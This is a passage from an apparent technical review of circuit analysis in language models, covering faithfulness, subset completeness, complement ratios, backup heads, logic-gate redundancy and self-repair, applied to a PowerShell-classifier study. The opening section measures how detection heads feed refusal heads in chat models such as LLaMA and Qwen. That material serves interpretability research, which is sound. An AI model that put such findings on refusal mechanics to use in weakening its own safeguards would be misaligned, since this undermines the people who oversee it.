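The experiment swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral runs, then measured how much the refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction. The percentages below are the share of the gap between the two runs that the swap accounted for.

| Model | Neutral outputs into the harmful run | Harmful outputs into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
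| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In Qwen3, the same detection heads account for a fifth of the gap in one direction and three-fifths in the other. Chu and colleagues measured the refusal heads' contribution rather than whether the model refused, so no threshold is involved, and both columns use the same gap as the denominator. The two columns would match if the detection heads simply added a fixed amount to the refusal heads' output, so their effect must depend on what the rest of the network is doing.

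The refusal heads may respond to any one of several signals. Adding the detection heads' signal to a neutral run would then be enough to activate them, while removing it from a harmful run would leave the other signals in place. Alternatively, the refusal heads' response may level off once the signal is strong, so that removing some of it has little effect. The patching results don't distinguish between these explanations.

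LLaMA 3 differs most from the others. Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal may be more diffuse, or that the signal partly bypasses it. Fetterman describes classification in Llama-3.1, a later release, as more diffuse than in Foundation-Sec. The two findings may be related, but they involve different tasks and heads. The gap between the harmful and neutral runs was also much smaller in LLaMA 3, which makes percentages of that gap less stable.

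Fetterman's patches most likely copied benign outputs into malicious scripts, the direction shown in the left column, where the effects are smaller in all six models. If PowerShell classification has the same asymmetry, copying malicious outputs into benign scripts would shift the margin by more. Whether it would also flip more verdicts depends on how far the benign scripts' margins are from zero before patching.

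### The reference value

The other choice that affects the result is what to put in place of the heads' original outputs. Circuit researchers ran into this problem when they tested faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour alone. A common score is the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

100 × (margin with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (margin of the full model)

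This score exceeds 100 when the ablation removes components that made the correct answer less likely, and it is negative when the ablated model ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method. They listed six choices that define an ablation experiment:

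- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to intervene on whole components, on the connections between them or on complete paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

No two of the seven earlier studies in the comparison made all the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their "Mary and John" circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole components.

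Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Mean and resample ablation preserve what the prompts share, including general grammar processing, so a circuit can score well without doing that common work itself.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Huang treats performance under resample ablation as an upper bound on how well a circuit would do alone, because resampling leaves in place the information common across inputs. Zero ablation removes that information too, but Huang cautions that some of the measured damage may come from zero being an unfamiliar value to the model.

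Two researchers who both report "zeroing a head" may have done different things. Huang audited a program that set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed its heads together, which removed a slice of the combined output rather than one head's contribution. When Huang corrected the error, the heads' new estimated effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the earlier ones, and none of the five most important heads were the same.

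In Foundation-Sec, the four-head bundle accounts for 40 percent of the average margin when ablated and 81 percent when patched. The choice of partner script also matters. Both scripts in a pair contain the same suspicious command, so patching preserves much of the heads' information about it. Patching from a benign script without that command would replace this information too, and might flip more verdicts with the same heads.

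## What it means for a circuit to be complete

A circuit is complete if it contains every component that the model uses to produce the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Wang and colleagues proposed these two criteria along with faithfulness, and later studies use or adapt all three. Their "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small does well on some of the tests but badly on the hardest one.

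### The "Mary and John" circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The margin is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small's margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

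The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
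| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads similar to the three name movers they had already identified. They removed all three at once, and the margin fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated the path patching on the model without them, heads that had contributed little before were now the main source of the correct name. One of the negative name movers, L10H7, had switched from lowering the margin to raising it.

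Wang and colleagues counted eight heads as backups because they belonged to no other class and had a direct effect of more than 2 percent after the name movers were removed, a cutoff the paper describes as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mostly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spare parts, but they didn't test this.

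### Faithfulness

Let *F*(*M*) be the average margin of the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) the average margin when only the circuit *C* runs normally and every head outside it is at its mean. The faithfulness gap is

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

For the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46, which is 13 percent of the full model's margin of 3.56. The often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance comes from this result. However, a table in their appendix gives the intact circuit a margin of 2.62 instead of 3.10, which would be 74 percent. They don't explain the difference, which may come from a different sample of sentences or an earlier version of the circuit.

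A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel. Either one alone would match the full model exactly, but a researcher who reported only one would miss half of what the model uses.

A smaller circuit, built as a baseline, has 13 heads and leaves out all the backups, both negative name movers, and three of the less clear-cut induction and duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so by this measure it does better than the full 26-head circuit. Some of the omitted heads raise the margin and others lower it, so the effects of leaving them out may partly cancel.

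### Subset completeness

To detect missing components, Wang and colleagues compare the circuit with the model after damaging both in the same way. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

Here *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without the heads in *K*, and *M* ∖ *K* is the full model without them. If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing *K* should degrade both similarly. In the example of two parallel circuits, removing the listed one leaves *C* empty, but the model still answers correctly through the other.

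If *K* is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap. If *K* is the whole circuit, the score compares the model without the circuit to a model in which every head is at its mean. Checking only these two cases can miss an incomplete circuit. Suppose a behaviour needs head P and also needs either Q or R, and the circuit lists only P and Q. The circuit works alone, and the model fails without it because P is gone. Only removing Q by itself reveals that R is missing, because the circuit then fails while the model still works with P and R.

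Any subset could be the one that exposes a missing head, so the definition covers all of them. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to run, although a bundle of four heads like Fetterman's has only 16. Wang and colleagues chose theirs in three ways:

- They drew subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They searched greedily for bad cases. Starting from an empty *K*, they drew ten random candidates from the circuit, added the highest-scoring one and repeated. After ten such searches they kept the five sets with the largest incompleteness scores.

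The 13-head circuit failed the completeness test on random subsets of heads and on whole classes because it has no backup name movers. When the name movers are removed from the full model, the backups take over and the model keeps about 95 percent of its margin. When they are removed from the circuit, no remaining head can copy the name to the output. The circuit's faithfulness score did not reflect this gap because the backups do little while the name movers are working.

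The 26-head circuit did much better on these two kinds of subset, and Wang and colleagues describe all its scores on them as small. But the appendix lists a margin of 2.11 for the circuit without the name movers, against roughly 3.4 for the model, and a gap of about 1.3 points is hard to call small.

The greedy search found much worse cases, with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original margin. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) This search also produced similarly large scores for the 13-head circuit, so adding the backups and the other omitted heads solved only part of the problem. The damaging sets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing in these cases.

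The printed version of the search picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own margin. A search that instead picked the head whose removal most widens the gap between the circuit and the model might find sets with even larger scores.

### Minimality

The full model passes every test so far, since it is perfectly faithful to itself and leaves nothing out. Minimality rules out such padding. For each head *v* in the circuit, there has to be some set *K* of other listed heads for which removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

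|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

Removing other heads first can reveal a backup head's effect. In the appendix table, removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's margin from 2.62 to 2.11. Removing six of the backups as well, one after another, lowers it to 0.81. If each backup had been removed only from the intact circuit, all of them could easily have seemed irrelevant.

All 26 heads passed, but Wang and colleagues set a low threshold, accepting any effect of at least 1 percent of the model's original margin. Two of the backup heads only just reached it, moving the circuit's margin from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the effect. Removing the name mover L9H6 after the other two name movers raised the margin by 0.2, which counts in the head's favour as much as a drop of the same size.

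### The complement ratio

Many later studies replace the search over subsets with a single test that removes the whole circuit and measures what the rest of the model can still do. This test requires far less computation than the search. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, citing earlier work that found estimates from too few subsets unreliable.

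Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, express the result as a ratio:

complement ratio = [*m*(*M* ∖ *C*) − *m*(∅)] ÷ [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is the average of the chosen measure, such as the margin, and *m*(∅) is its value when every component is at its mean. A ratio of 0 is best, because it means the model does no better without the circuit than with every component at its mean. A ratio of 1 means that removing the circuit left *m* unchanged. Replacing *M* ∖ *C* with *C* in the formula gives a normalised faithfulness score, for which 1 is best. These studies call the complement ratio "completeness", so a low completeness score indicates a more complete circuit.

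Marks and colleagues used both scores on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Their circuits in the small model Pythia-70M consist of features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network picks out. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) evaluated circuits for the same task and model in the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the scores to Llama 3.1-8B, the raw model behind both PowerShell classifiers. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both scores.

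A good complement ratio can be much easier to achieve than good faithfulness, because breaking one essential step is enough to stop a process, while carrying it out takes all the steps. Marks and colleagues could eliminate Pythia's performance by ablating only a few features, but one of their circuits, with 86 nodes, recovered just 21 percent of the performance on its own.

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this using logic gates. When several routes can each do the job, a circuit needs only one of them for the best faithfulness but all of them for the best score on removal. When several inputs are needed together, a circuit must contain all of them to be faithful, but only one to do well on removal. Their proof assumes that each such group feeds directly into the output. With longer chains, a circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete, as with P, Q and R:

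| What the behaviour needs | Circuit lists | Faithfulness | Complement test | Subset completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | P | passes | fails | fails |
| P and Q | P | fails | passes | fails |
| P, and either Q or R | P and Q | passes | passes | fails |

The 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small is probably a real example of the bottom row. It contains the S-inhibition heads (P) and the name movers (Q), but not the backups (R). When Wang and colleagues removed only the four S-inhibition heads from the 26-head circuit, the margin fell to 0.24, even though all the name movers and backups remained. The backups evidently need the S-inhibition signal too. Unless GPT-2 has another route outside both circuits, removing the 13 heads from the full model would therefore probably destroy most of its performance and produce a good complement ratio, even though the circuit lacks the eight backups.

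Subset completeness is the strictest of these criteria, but only if the search finds a subset that gives a poor result. One such subset proves that something is missing from the circuit, but a search that tests only a few hundred of the 67 million subsets could miss it.

### Necessity and coverage of inputs

Completeness differs from necessity because a complete circuit has to include components that aren't necessary for the task. The three name movers aren't necessary for the "Mary and John" task, even as a group, but they do most of the copying in the intact model. The four S-inhibition heads are much closer to being necessary, but they aren't a complete circuit on their own. The complement test checks whether all the circuit's components together are necessary.

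All of these tests can also miss a necessary component. Wang and colleagues found that removing GPT-2's first MLP layer reversed the sign of the average margin. The layer isn't in the circuit, but this omission can't create a gap between *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) and *F*(*M* ∖ *K*), because all MLP layers stay active in both cases. The subset test can therefore show only that a head-level circuit is complete among the heads.

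Coverage is the range of inputs a circuit works for. All the scores above are averages over a chosen set of inputs, so a circuit could score well on the 15 sentence templates and fail on sentences with another structure. Marks and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because components in the first layers tend to respond to particular words, and their test sentences didn't always contain the words from the sentences used to find the circuits. They therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards.

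Averages can also hide failures within the test set. If the model has a margin of 3.5 on every sentence, while the circuit has 7 on half of them and 0 on the rest, the faithfulness gap is zero. Scoring each input separately avoids this but makes normalised faithfulness unstable. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on a corrupted version, the baseline. The circuit scored 0.10. Dividing the circuit's gain over the baseline by the model's small gain gave a normalised faithfulness of 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance.

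Wu and Barez propose a score that penalises deviations in either direction and stays between 0 and 1. The circuit scores 0 on this question. The complement ratio would need a similar correction for any PowerShell script whose margin is close to its value with everything ablated.

### The off-by-one addition circuit

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, applied Wang and colleagues' criteria to a larger model, Gemma-2 (9B). They gave it addition examples in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for 3+3, which a model that follows the pattern answers with 7.

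Their circuit for the extra "+1" has 18 heads. One group records the unexpected answers in the examples, another carries the "+1" to the new question, and a third appears to combine the information into a final answer. Ye and colleagues measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, so in this example a negative margin means that the model prefers 7:

| What ran | Average margin |
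|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary addition examples | +7.17 |
| Full model, off-by-one examples | −1.26 |
| Circuit alone, off-by-one examples | +0.56 |

The examples shift the full model by 8.43 points and the circuit alone by 6.61, which gives a faithfulness of 78.4 percent. But the circuit's average margin is still positive, meaning it scores the ordinary answer higher on average.

For the subset test, Ye and colleagues removed random and greedily chosen sets of heads from both the circuit and the model. The two margins rose and fell together, but in most cases the model favored the off-by-one answer slightly more than the circuit did. Something outside the 18 heads evidently still supported the "+1". Ye and colleagues call the circuit "partially complete" and the best they could achieve with their method. Every head passed the minimality test with an effect above 2 percent.

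They then tried adding each unlisted head to the circuit in turn. Six heads each improved faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points, and adding all six raised it to 89 percent. The original search had missed them because it kept only heads whose direct effect on the output was above 2 percent. A seventh head made the circuit less faithful, and adding it along with the six brought the score back down to 82 percent. A researcher who cared only about faithfulness would leave that head out, even though the model evidently uses it. Ye and colleagues note that the three criteria constrain each other, so it is hard to satisfy them all at once.

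### What a flip rate can show

Of these tests, Fetterman's patching experiments are closest to the complement test. They intervene on the listed heads and leave the rest of the model running, but they patch the heads instead of ablating them.

The ablation results give a rough estimate of the complement ratio. Disabling the four-head bundle in Foundation-Sec reduced the margin from 4.71 points to 2.82. If the margin with everything ablated were zero, the ratio would be 0.60. Fetterman doesn't report that margin, but a value of +1 would give 0.49 and a value of −1 would give 0.67. All three ratios are far from 0, so the four heads are not a complete circuit by this criterion.

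Fetterman never ran the heads by themselves, so the flip rate doesn't measure faithfulness and gives only the model's results for the subset comparison. It also doesn't test minimality, which requires removing single heads from the circuit.

Patching a few heads can flip every answer if the behavior depends on them heavily enough, so a flip rate of 100 percent doesn't show that a circuit is complete. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six heads that carry the "+1" with their outputs from ordinary addition, Gemma's accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86 percent to 0, and it gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The six "+1" heads are a third of the circuit, and even the full circuit is only partially complete.

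A low flip rate is more informative. Patching every head that carries the difference between two scripts would flip any correctly classified pair. A rate of 15 or 49 percent therefore shows that the list of heads is incomplete for the pairs whose verdict did not change, but it does not show how much the list leaves out.

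## Redundant routes and backup heads

A verdict may stay the same after patching because the model carries the same evidence along a second route. The redundancy hypothesis is that there is a set of components T, outside the patched set S, such that patching either set alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but patching both lowers the margin by more than the sum of the two separate drops.

The second condition matters because components that merely add to the margin can produce the same flips. In the three invented models below, a malicious script has a margin of +3, which includes a constant bias of −1 towards benign. Patching a route removes its evidence.

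| How S and T combine | Intact | S patched | T patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active together: a later head adds 4 points if it receives the evidence from S or T | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Self-repair: S adds 4 points, and T adds 3 points only when S's evidence is missing | +3 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Simple addition: S and T add 2 points each | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

All three models keep their verdict when a researcher patches one route and flip when the researcher patches both. Patching both lowers the margin by 4 points in every model, but the drops from patching each route alone add up to 0 points when the routes are active together, 1 point with self-repair and 4 points with simple addition. To tell self-repair from routes that are active together, the researcher can record T's output while patching S, because T's output changes only under self-repair.

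If the contributions of S and T simply add, neither is redundant. T carries a different part of the evidence, so a list that contains only S is incomplete.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe such combinations as logic gates. Several sending components feed a receiving component B, and the type of gate depends on what happens to B's effect on the output when a researcher ablates the senders:

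- In an AND gate, B has an effect only if every sender is active.
- In an OR gate, B keeps its full effect as long as one sender is active.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender supplies part of B's effect, so every ablation reduces it.

The smallest test case is a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Both heads always output 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second always outputs 1.5. The two outputs add up to *x*, and a final function turns *x* into the network's output. That function uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

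| Gate | Final function | Both heads on | Only head 1 on | Only head 2 on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads on and switches one off. It finds both heads of the AND gate but neither head of the OR gate, because the OR gate's output stays at 1 when only one head is off.

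Denoising starts with both heads off and switches one on, which gives the opposite results for these two gates. In the ADDER gate, switching either head on or off changes the output, so either method finds both heads.

These results assume that the researcher tests each head with the other in its starting state. Many search programs instead test the components in turn and leave out each one they reject. In the OR gate, such a search switches off head 1, finds no change in the output and leaves that head off. Switching off head 2 then changes the output to 0, so the search keeps head 2. It reports only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them.

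Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, pruned GPT-2 small to find circuits that continue sequences such as the months. They kept a component if removing it took performance below 80 percent of the original. They note that this rule should keep any head that accounts for 20 percent of performance, unless the head has backups.

A backup that contributes nothing until another component is disabled is even harder to find, because noising and denoising can both miss it when it is tested alone. In the self-repair example, T contributes nothing in the intact run. Noising T therefore removes nothing, and denoising T restores nothing, because it only copies T's output from the intact run into the corrupted one. Researchers can detect T only by disabling S first and then testing T, which is how they found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

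### Searching in both directions

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues run a search once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the connections each run selects. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To build one circuit, they score each connection on its combined effects under noising and denoising. Running both searches at most doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of *N* components would take 2ᴺ ablations.

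The method was added to three existing search programs. ACDC removes connections one at a time. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, with all the others intact. EdgePruning uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. With noising alone, EAP should find no OR-gate connections, and the other two should find about one per OR gate.

The tests used GPT-2 small on three tasks: the "Mary and John" sentences, the sentences about the end year of a war, and agreement in sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves". Chen and colleagues built circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections and applied the complement test, so lower accuracy after removal means a more complete circuit. On the names task, removing 1,000 connections left these accuracies:

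| Search program | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| EdgePruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Denoising alone achieves most of the improvement, as expected if OR gates were the main omission, but its circuits are much less faithful because they lack parts of the AND gates. The combined circuits are about as faithful as those from noising.

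EAP gains the most from the combined search, in line with the theory. With 5,000 connections, the combined search lowers EAP's remaining accuracy from 29 to 9 percent and ACDC's from 26 to 21 percent.

Noising circuits also vary more between runs. With EdgePruning and 1,000 connections, two noising circuits for the names task differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two circuits from the combined search. OR gates would cause this, since a faithful circuit needs only one member of the gate, and which one the search keeps depends on the random starting point.

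### The gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues also ablated one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the receiver's remaining effect on the output. They used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

| Gate | Both connections intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
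| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The numbers match the definitions closely, although this is partly because the sorting procedure already selects connections that behave this way.

In the circuit for the names task, the heads that feed an OR gate almost always belong to the same functional class. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name mover. AND gates tend to join heads with different functions, such as the previous-token and duplicate-token heads that an induction head needs. ADDER gates often combine early and late layers, and the three name movers add their results at the output.

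GPT-2 small contains interchangeable routes, and they are found, as one would expect, among heads that do the same job. But ADDER gates contribute much more to the output than OR gates do, so even in this model, a head missing from a circuit may well supply its own part of the answer rather than duplicate another head's part.

The results don't show how redundant GPT-2 small is overall, because ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of the three types of connection, while EAP and EdgePruning find far fewer OR connections. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections are labeled AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the sizes equal. They acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, where a component responds to either input but not to both.

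### Preemption and non-transitivity

Philosophers of causation knew of these problems long before researchers began patching neural networks. The philosopher David Lewis defined one event as causally dependent on another if it occurs when the other does and would not occur otherwise. Patching and ablation apply the same test to model components. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has therefore inherited the test's known weaknesses.

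Overdetermination occurs when several causes are present at once and each would be enough alone. Removing any one of them leaves the effect unchanged, so each looks irrelevant. An OR gate under noising is an example.

Self-repair has the form of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a programming language for causal models, gives the example of a private who charges on a general's order. The general's order caused the charge, but the charge didn't depend on it, because a major's order would have made the private charge anyway.

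Interpretability researchers use "preemption" more loosely. *Skill Path* (2024), a study of circuits in language models, applies it to redundant causes in general. The narrower sense is useful here because a backup cause may leave no trace in the intact model.

Mueller's other concern is that dependence is not always transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, in self-repair, ablating a head activates its backup and the answer then depends on the backup, but the answer is the same with or without the ablation.

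The logician Joseph Halpern shows that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A as long as A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller expects neurons and attention heads to rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence B at once and many paths from A bypass it. All paths from one layer to the next do pass through the whole residual stream between them, but the stream is too coarse a unit to interpret easily.

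In Foundation-Sec's minimal route, the verdict need not depend on L0H11, even if L0H11 affects the heads in layer 12 and those heads affect the verdict. A researcher has to test that dependence directly.

The reverse mistake is to discard a component because it has no measurable effect on the output. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed into features for number sequences and then into features for increasing sequences. The first search missed these earlier steps because it kept only components with a large enough effect on the output.

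### Self-repair after ablation

The researchers who found the backup name movers suspected that dropout in training had produced them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated an entire attention layer while a model recalled facts, another attention layer compensated. Each ablation affected only a few of the later layers.

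Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text rather than hand-picked tasks. Self-repair occurred in all these settings, but it did not fully restore the head's direct effect on the output. It also varied greatly between prompts, and on some it more than made up for the lost effect.

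They identified two mechanisms that compensate for a removed head. The first is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the vector smaller, the division enlarges everything that is left. In the second, which they call anti-erasure, a few neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output cancel less when the head is missing.

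In a model like Llama, the final normalisation multiplies both logits by the same positive factor, so it can change the size of the margin but not its sign. Only anti-erasure can therefore keep the classification from flipping. A researcher who finds that later components have "repaired" part of a margin still needs to know whether anything other than rescaling was involved.

The variation between prompts fits a flip rate between 0 and 100 percent, because the same ablation could flip the verdict on one script but not on another. It is weaker evidence for why some verdicts hold with almost no loss of margin, since the repair was usually incomplete.

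### In-context fixation in Pythia-1B

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) uses self-repair to explain a classification result. Liu gave language models eight labelled examples followed by a new item. When every example had the label "cat", Pythia-1B never preferred "dog" for a description of a dog. With a balanced set of labels, it did so 56 percent of the time.

Liu then copied outputs from runs with balanced labels into the all-"cat" runs. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 of the balanced runs. Patching individual heads, strongest first, recovered these shares of the gap:

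| Heads patched | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| L10H5 | 16.7% |
| L10H5 and L8H0 | 39.1% |
| The same two, L7H2 and L10H4 | 87.6% |
| The same four and four more | 129.8% |

Four of the model's 128 heads are thus nearly enough to undo the fixation. They seem to reinforce one another, because no head alone recovers more than 16.7 percent, and four heads would recover at most 67 percent if their effects simply added.

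However, Liu measured probabilities, and a fixed change in a logit moves a probability more when the probability starts near 0.4 than near 0.05. If the averages from the layer experiment also hold here, one head raises the log-odds of "dog" by about 0.9, two by 1.6 and four by 2.6. On that scale, the heads' contributions may just add together.

Ablating heads by setting them to zero, however, did not reduce the fixation, and the probability of "dog" stayed close to zero. Liu concludes that the four heads are sufficient but not necessary, and that redundant pathways compensate for their loss.

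The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The discussion refers to ablating the four heads, but the results describe ablating the heads with the largest direct effect on the two labels' logits, which are L10H5 and L11H2, and L11H2 isn't one of the four.

The ablation also made the model worse with balanced labels, so these heads evidently help produce labels in general. The patch from a balanced run supplies support for "dog", whereas ablation only removes support for "cat". Patching could therefore succeed where ablation fails even in a model with no backups.

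Liu also used path patching to test whether L10H5 acts through L11H2. Only 1.6 percent of the effect went through L11H2, so the two heads work mostly in parallel. Parallel heads can form either an OR gate or an ADDER gate, and this measurement doesn't distinguish the two.

### Bypasses in in-context learning

Redundancy also appears when researchers cut connections instead of ablating heads. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a circuit for classifying a text from labelled examples. It has three steps:

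1. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. It merges that encoding into the label token.
3. At the end of the prompt, it retrieves the labels of the examples that most resemble the new text.

They tested the circuit in Llama 3 8B on six sentence-classification datasets, with four examples per prompt. The model's accuracy was 68.55 percent with the examples and 50.65 percent without them. If the third step were the only way to use the examples, cutting all attention from their labels to the final token should have removed their benefit. Accuracy fell by 10.22 points, to about 58 percent, still well above the result without examples. Cutting the same number of random connections had almost no effect.

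Disabling the second step caused an even smaller drop, of 3.42 points. In a strict chain, breaking the second step should do about as much damage as breaking the third.

Cho and colleagues suggest three kinds of bypass. For example, several copies of the three-step circuit may run in parallel across different heads and layers. The final layer may also read the encoding of the new text directly, without using the examples' labels.

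The third possibility is that the final token copies a prediction the model made at an earlier example instead of retrieving the labels itself. By the time the model reaches the fourth example, for instance, it has already used the first three to predict that example's label.

Cutting the connections this shortcut needs lowered accuracy by 1.56 points. The shortcut may matter little, or the two routes may act as an OR gate, in which case the intact main route would keep the loss small. Cutting both routes together would show which is true. Cho and colleagues regard their three-step circuit as dominant and leave a full list of bypasses to future work.

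### What redundancy predicts for the PowerShell heads

Fetterman notes that a route can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has backup pathways. If the patched heads and a second route could each produce the full margin alone on every script, patching the heads would leave the margin unchanged. But patching the minimal route removed 77 percent of the average margin in Foundation-Sec and about 60 percent in Llama. Any redundancy must therefore be partial or limited to some of the scripts.

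If the head L12H2 were a backup for the four-head bundle, patching it along with the bundle should lower the margin further. The average drop was 3.81 points with L12H2 patched (assuming the mislabelled "Top-5" column includes it) and 3.82 without, so on average L12H2 isn't what keeps the verdict malicious.

Self-repair would also affect the comparison between ablation and patching. Patching the four heads lowered the margin about twice as much as ablating them. This is the ratio expected if effects add and the ablation value lies halfway between the heads' outputs on malicious and benign scripts. If self-repair offset some of the effect of ablation but not of patching, the ratio would be higher. The observed ratio is only weak evidence against self-repair, because the ablation value is unknown.

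Routes that are active together could be anywhere in the network, but self-repair, if it occurs, has to happen downstream of the patched heads. A response to patching heads in layer 12 must therefore come from that layer's MLP or from layers 13 to 31. Fetterman places the late evidence in attention around layers 12 and 13 and in MLP layers, but none of the sets listed for Foundation-Sec includes a head from layer 13. The study also doesn't report how later heads' outputs change after a patch.

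Redundancy would also make copying head outputs from malicious scripts into runs on benign scripts more effective than the reverse. The same asymmetry appears in the detection heads of chat models that refuse harmful requests. The PowerShell study reports only one direction, so its results can't confirm this.

Llama's results are more consistent with redundancy than Foundation-Sec's. Flips doubled from the stronger set to the diffuse set, as expected if the larger set covered every route in some scripts where the stronger set had not. The margin dropped by about 52 more points in total across the 74 pairs. If that whole drop came from 18 newly flipped scripts, they lost an average of about 2.9 extra points each. A spare route of that size is possible, but the heads' effects may also have simply added up in scripts whose margins were already close to zero.

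To tell the two apart, one would need to patch two non-overlapping sets of heads, separately and then together, and compare the margins of individual scripts. Fetterman doesn't report this comparison for either model.

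## What MLP layers contribute

Like the heads that Fetterman patched, MLP layers write to the residual stream, so MLP layers are an obvious place to look for whatever keeps a verdict malicious. An unlisted MLP layer can affect the margin by preparing the information that the listed heads read, by writing class evidence of its own, or by strengthening or opposing what the heads have written.

### How much of this work a patch to the heads captures

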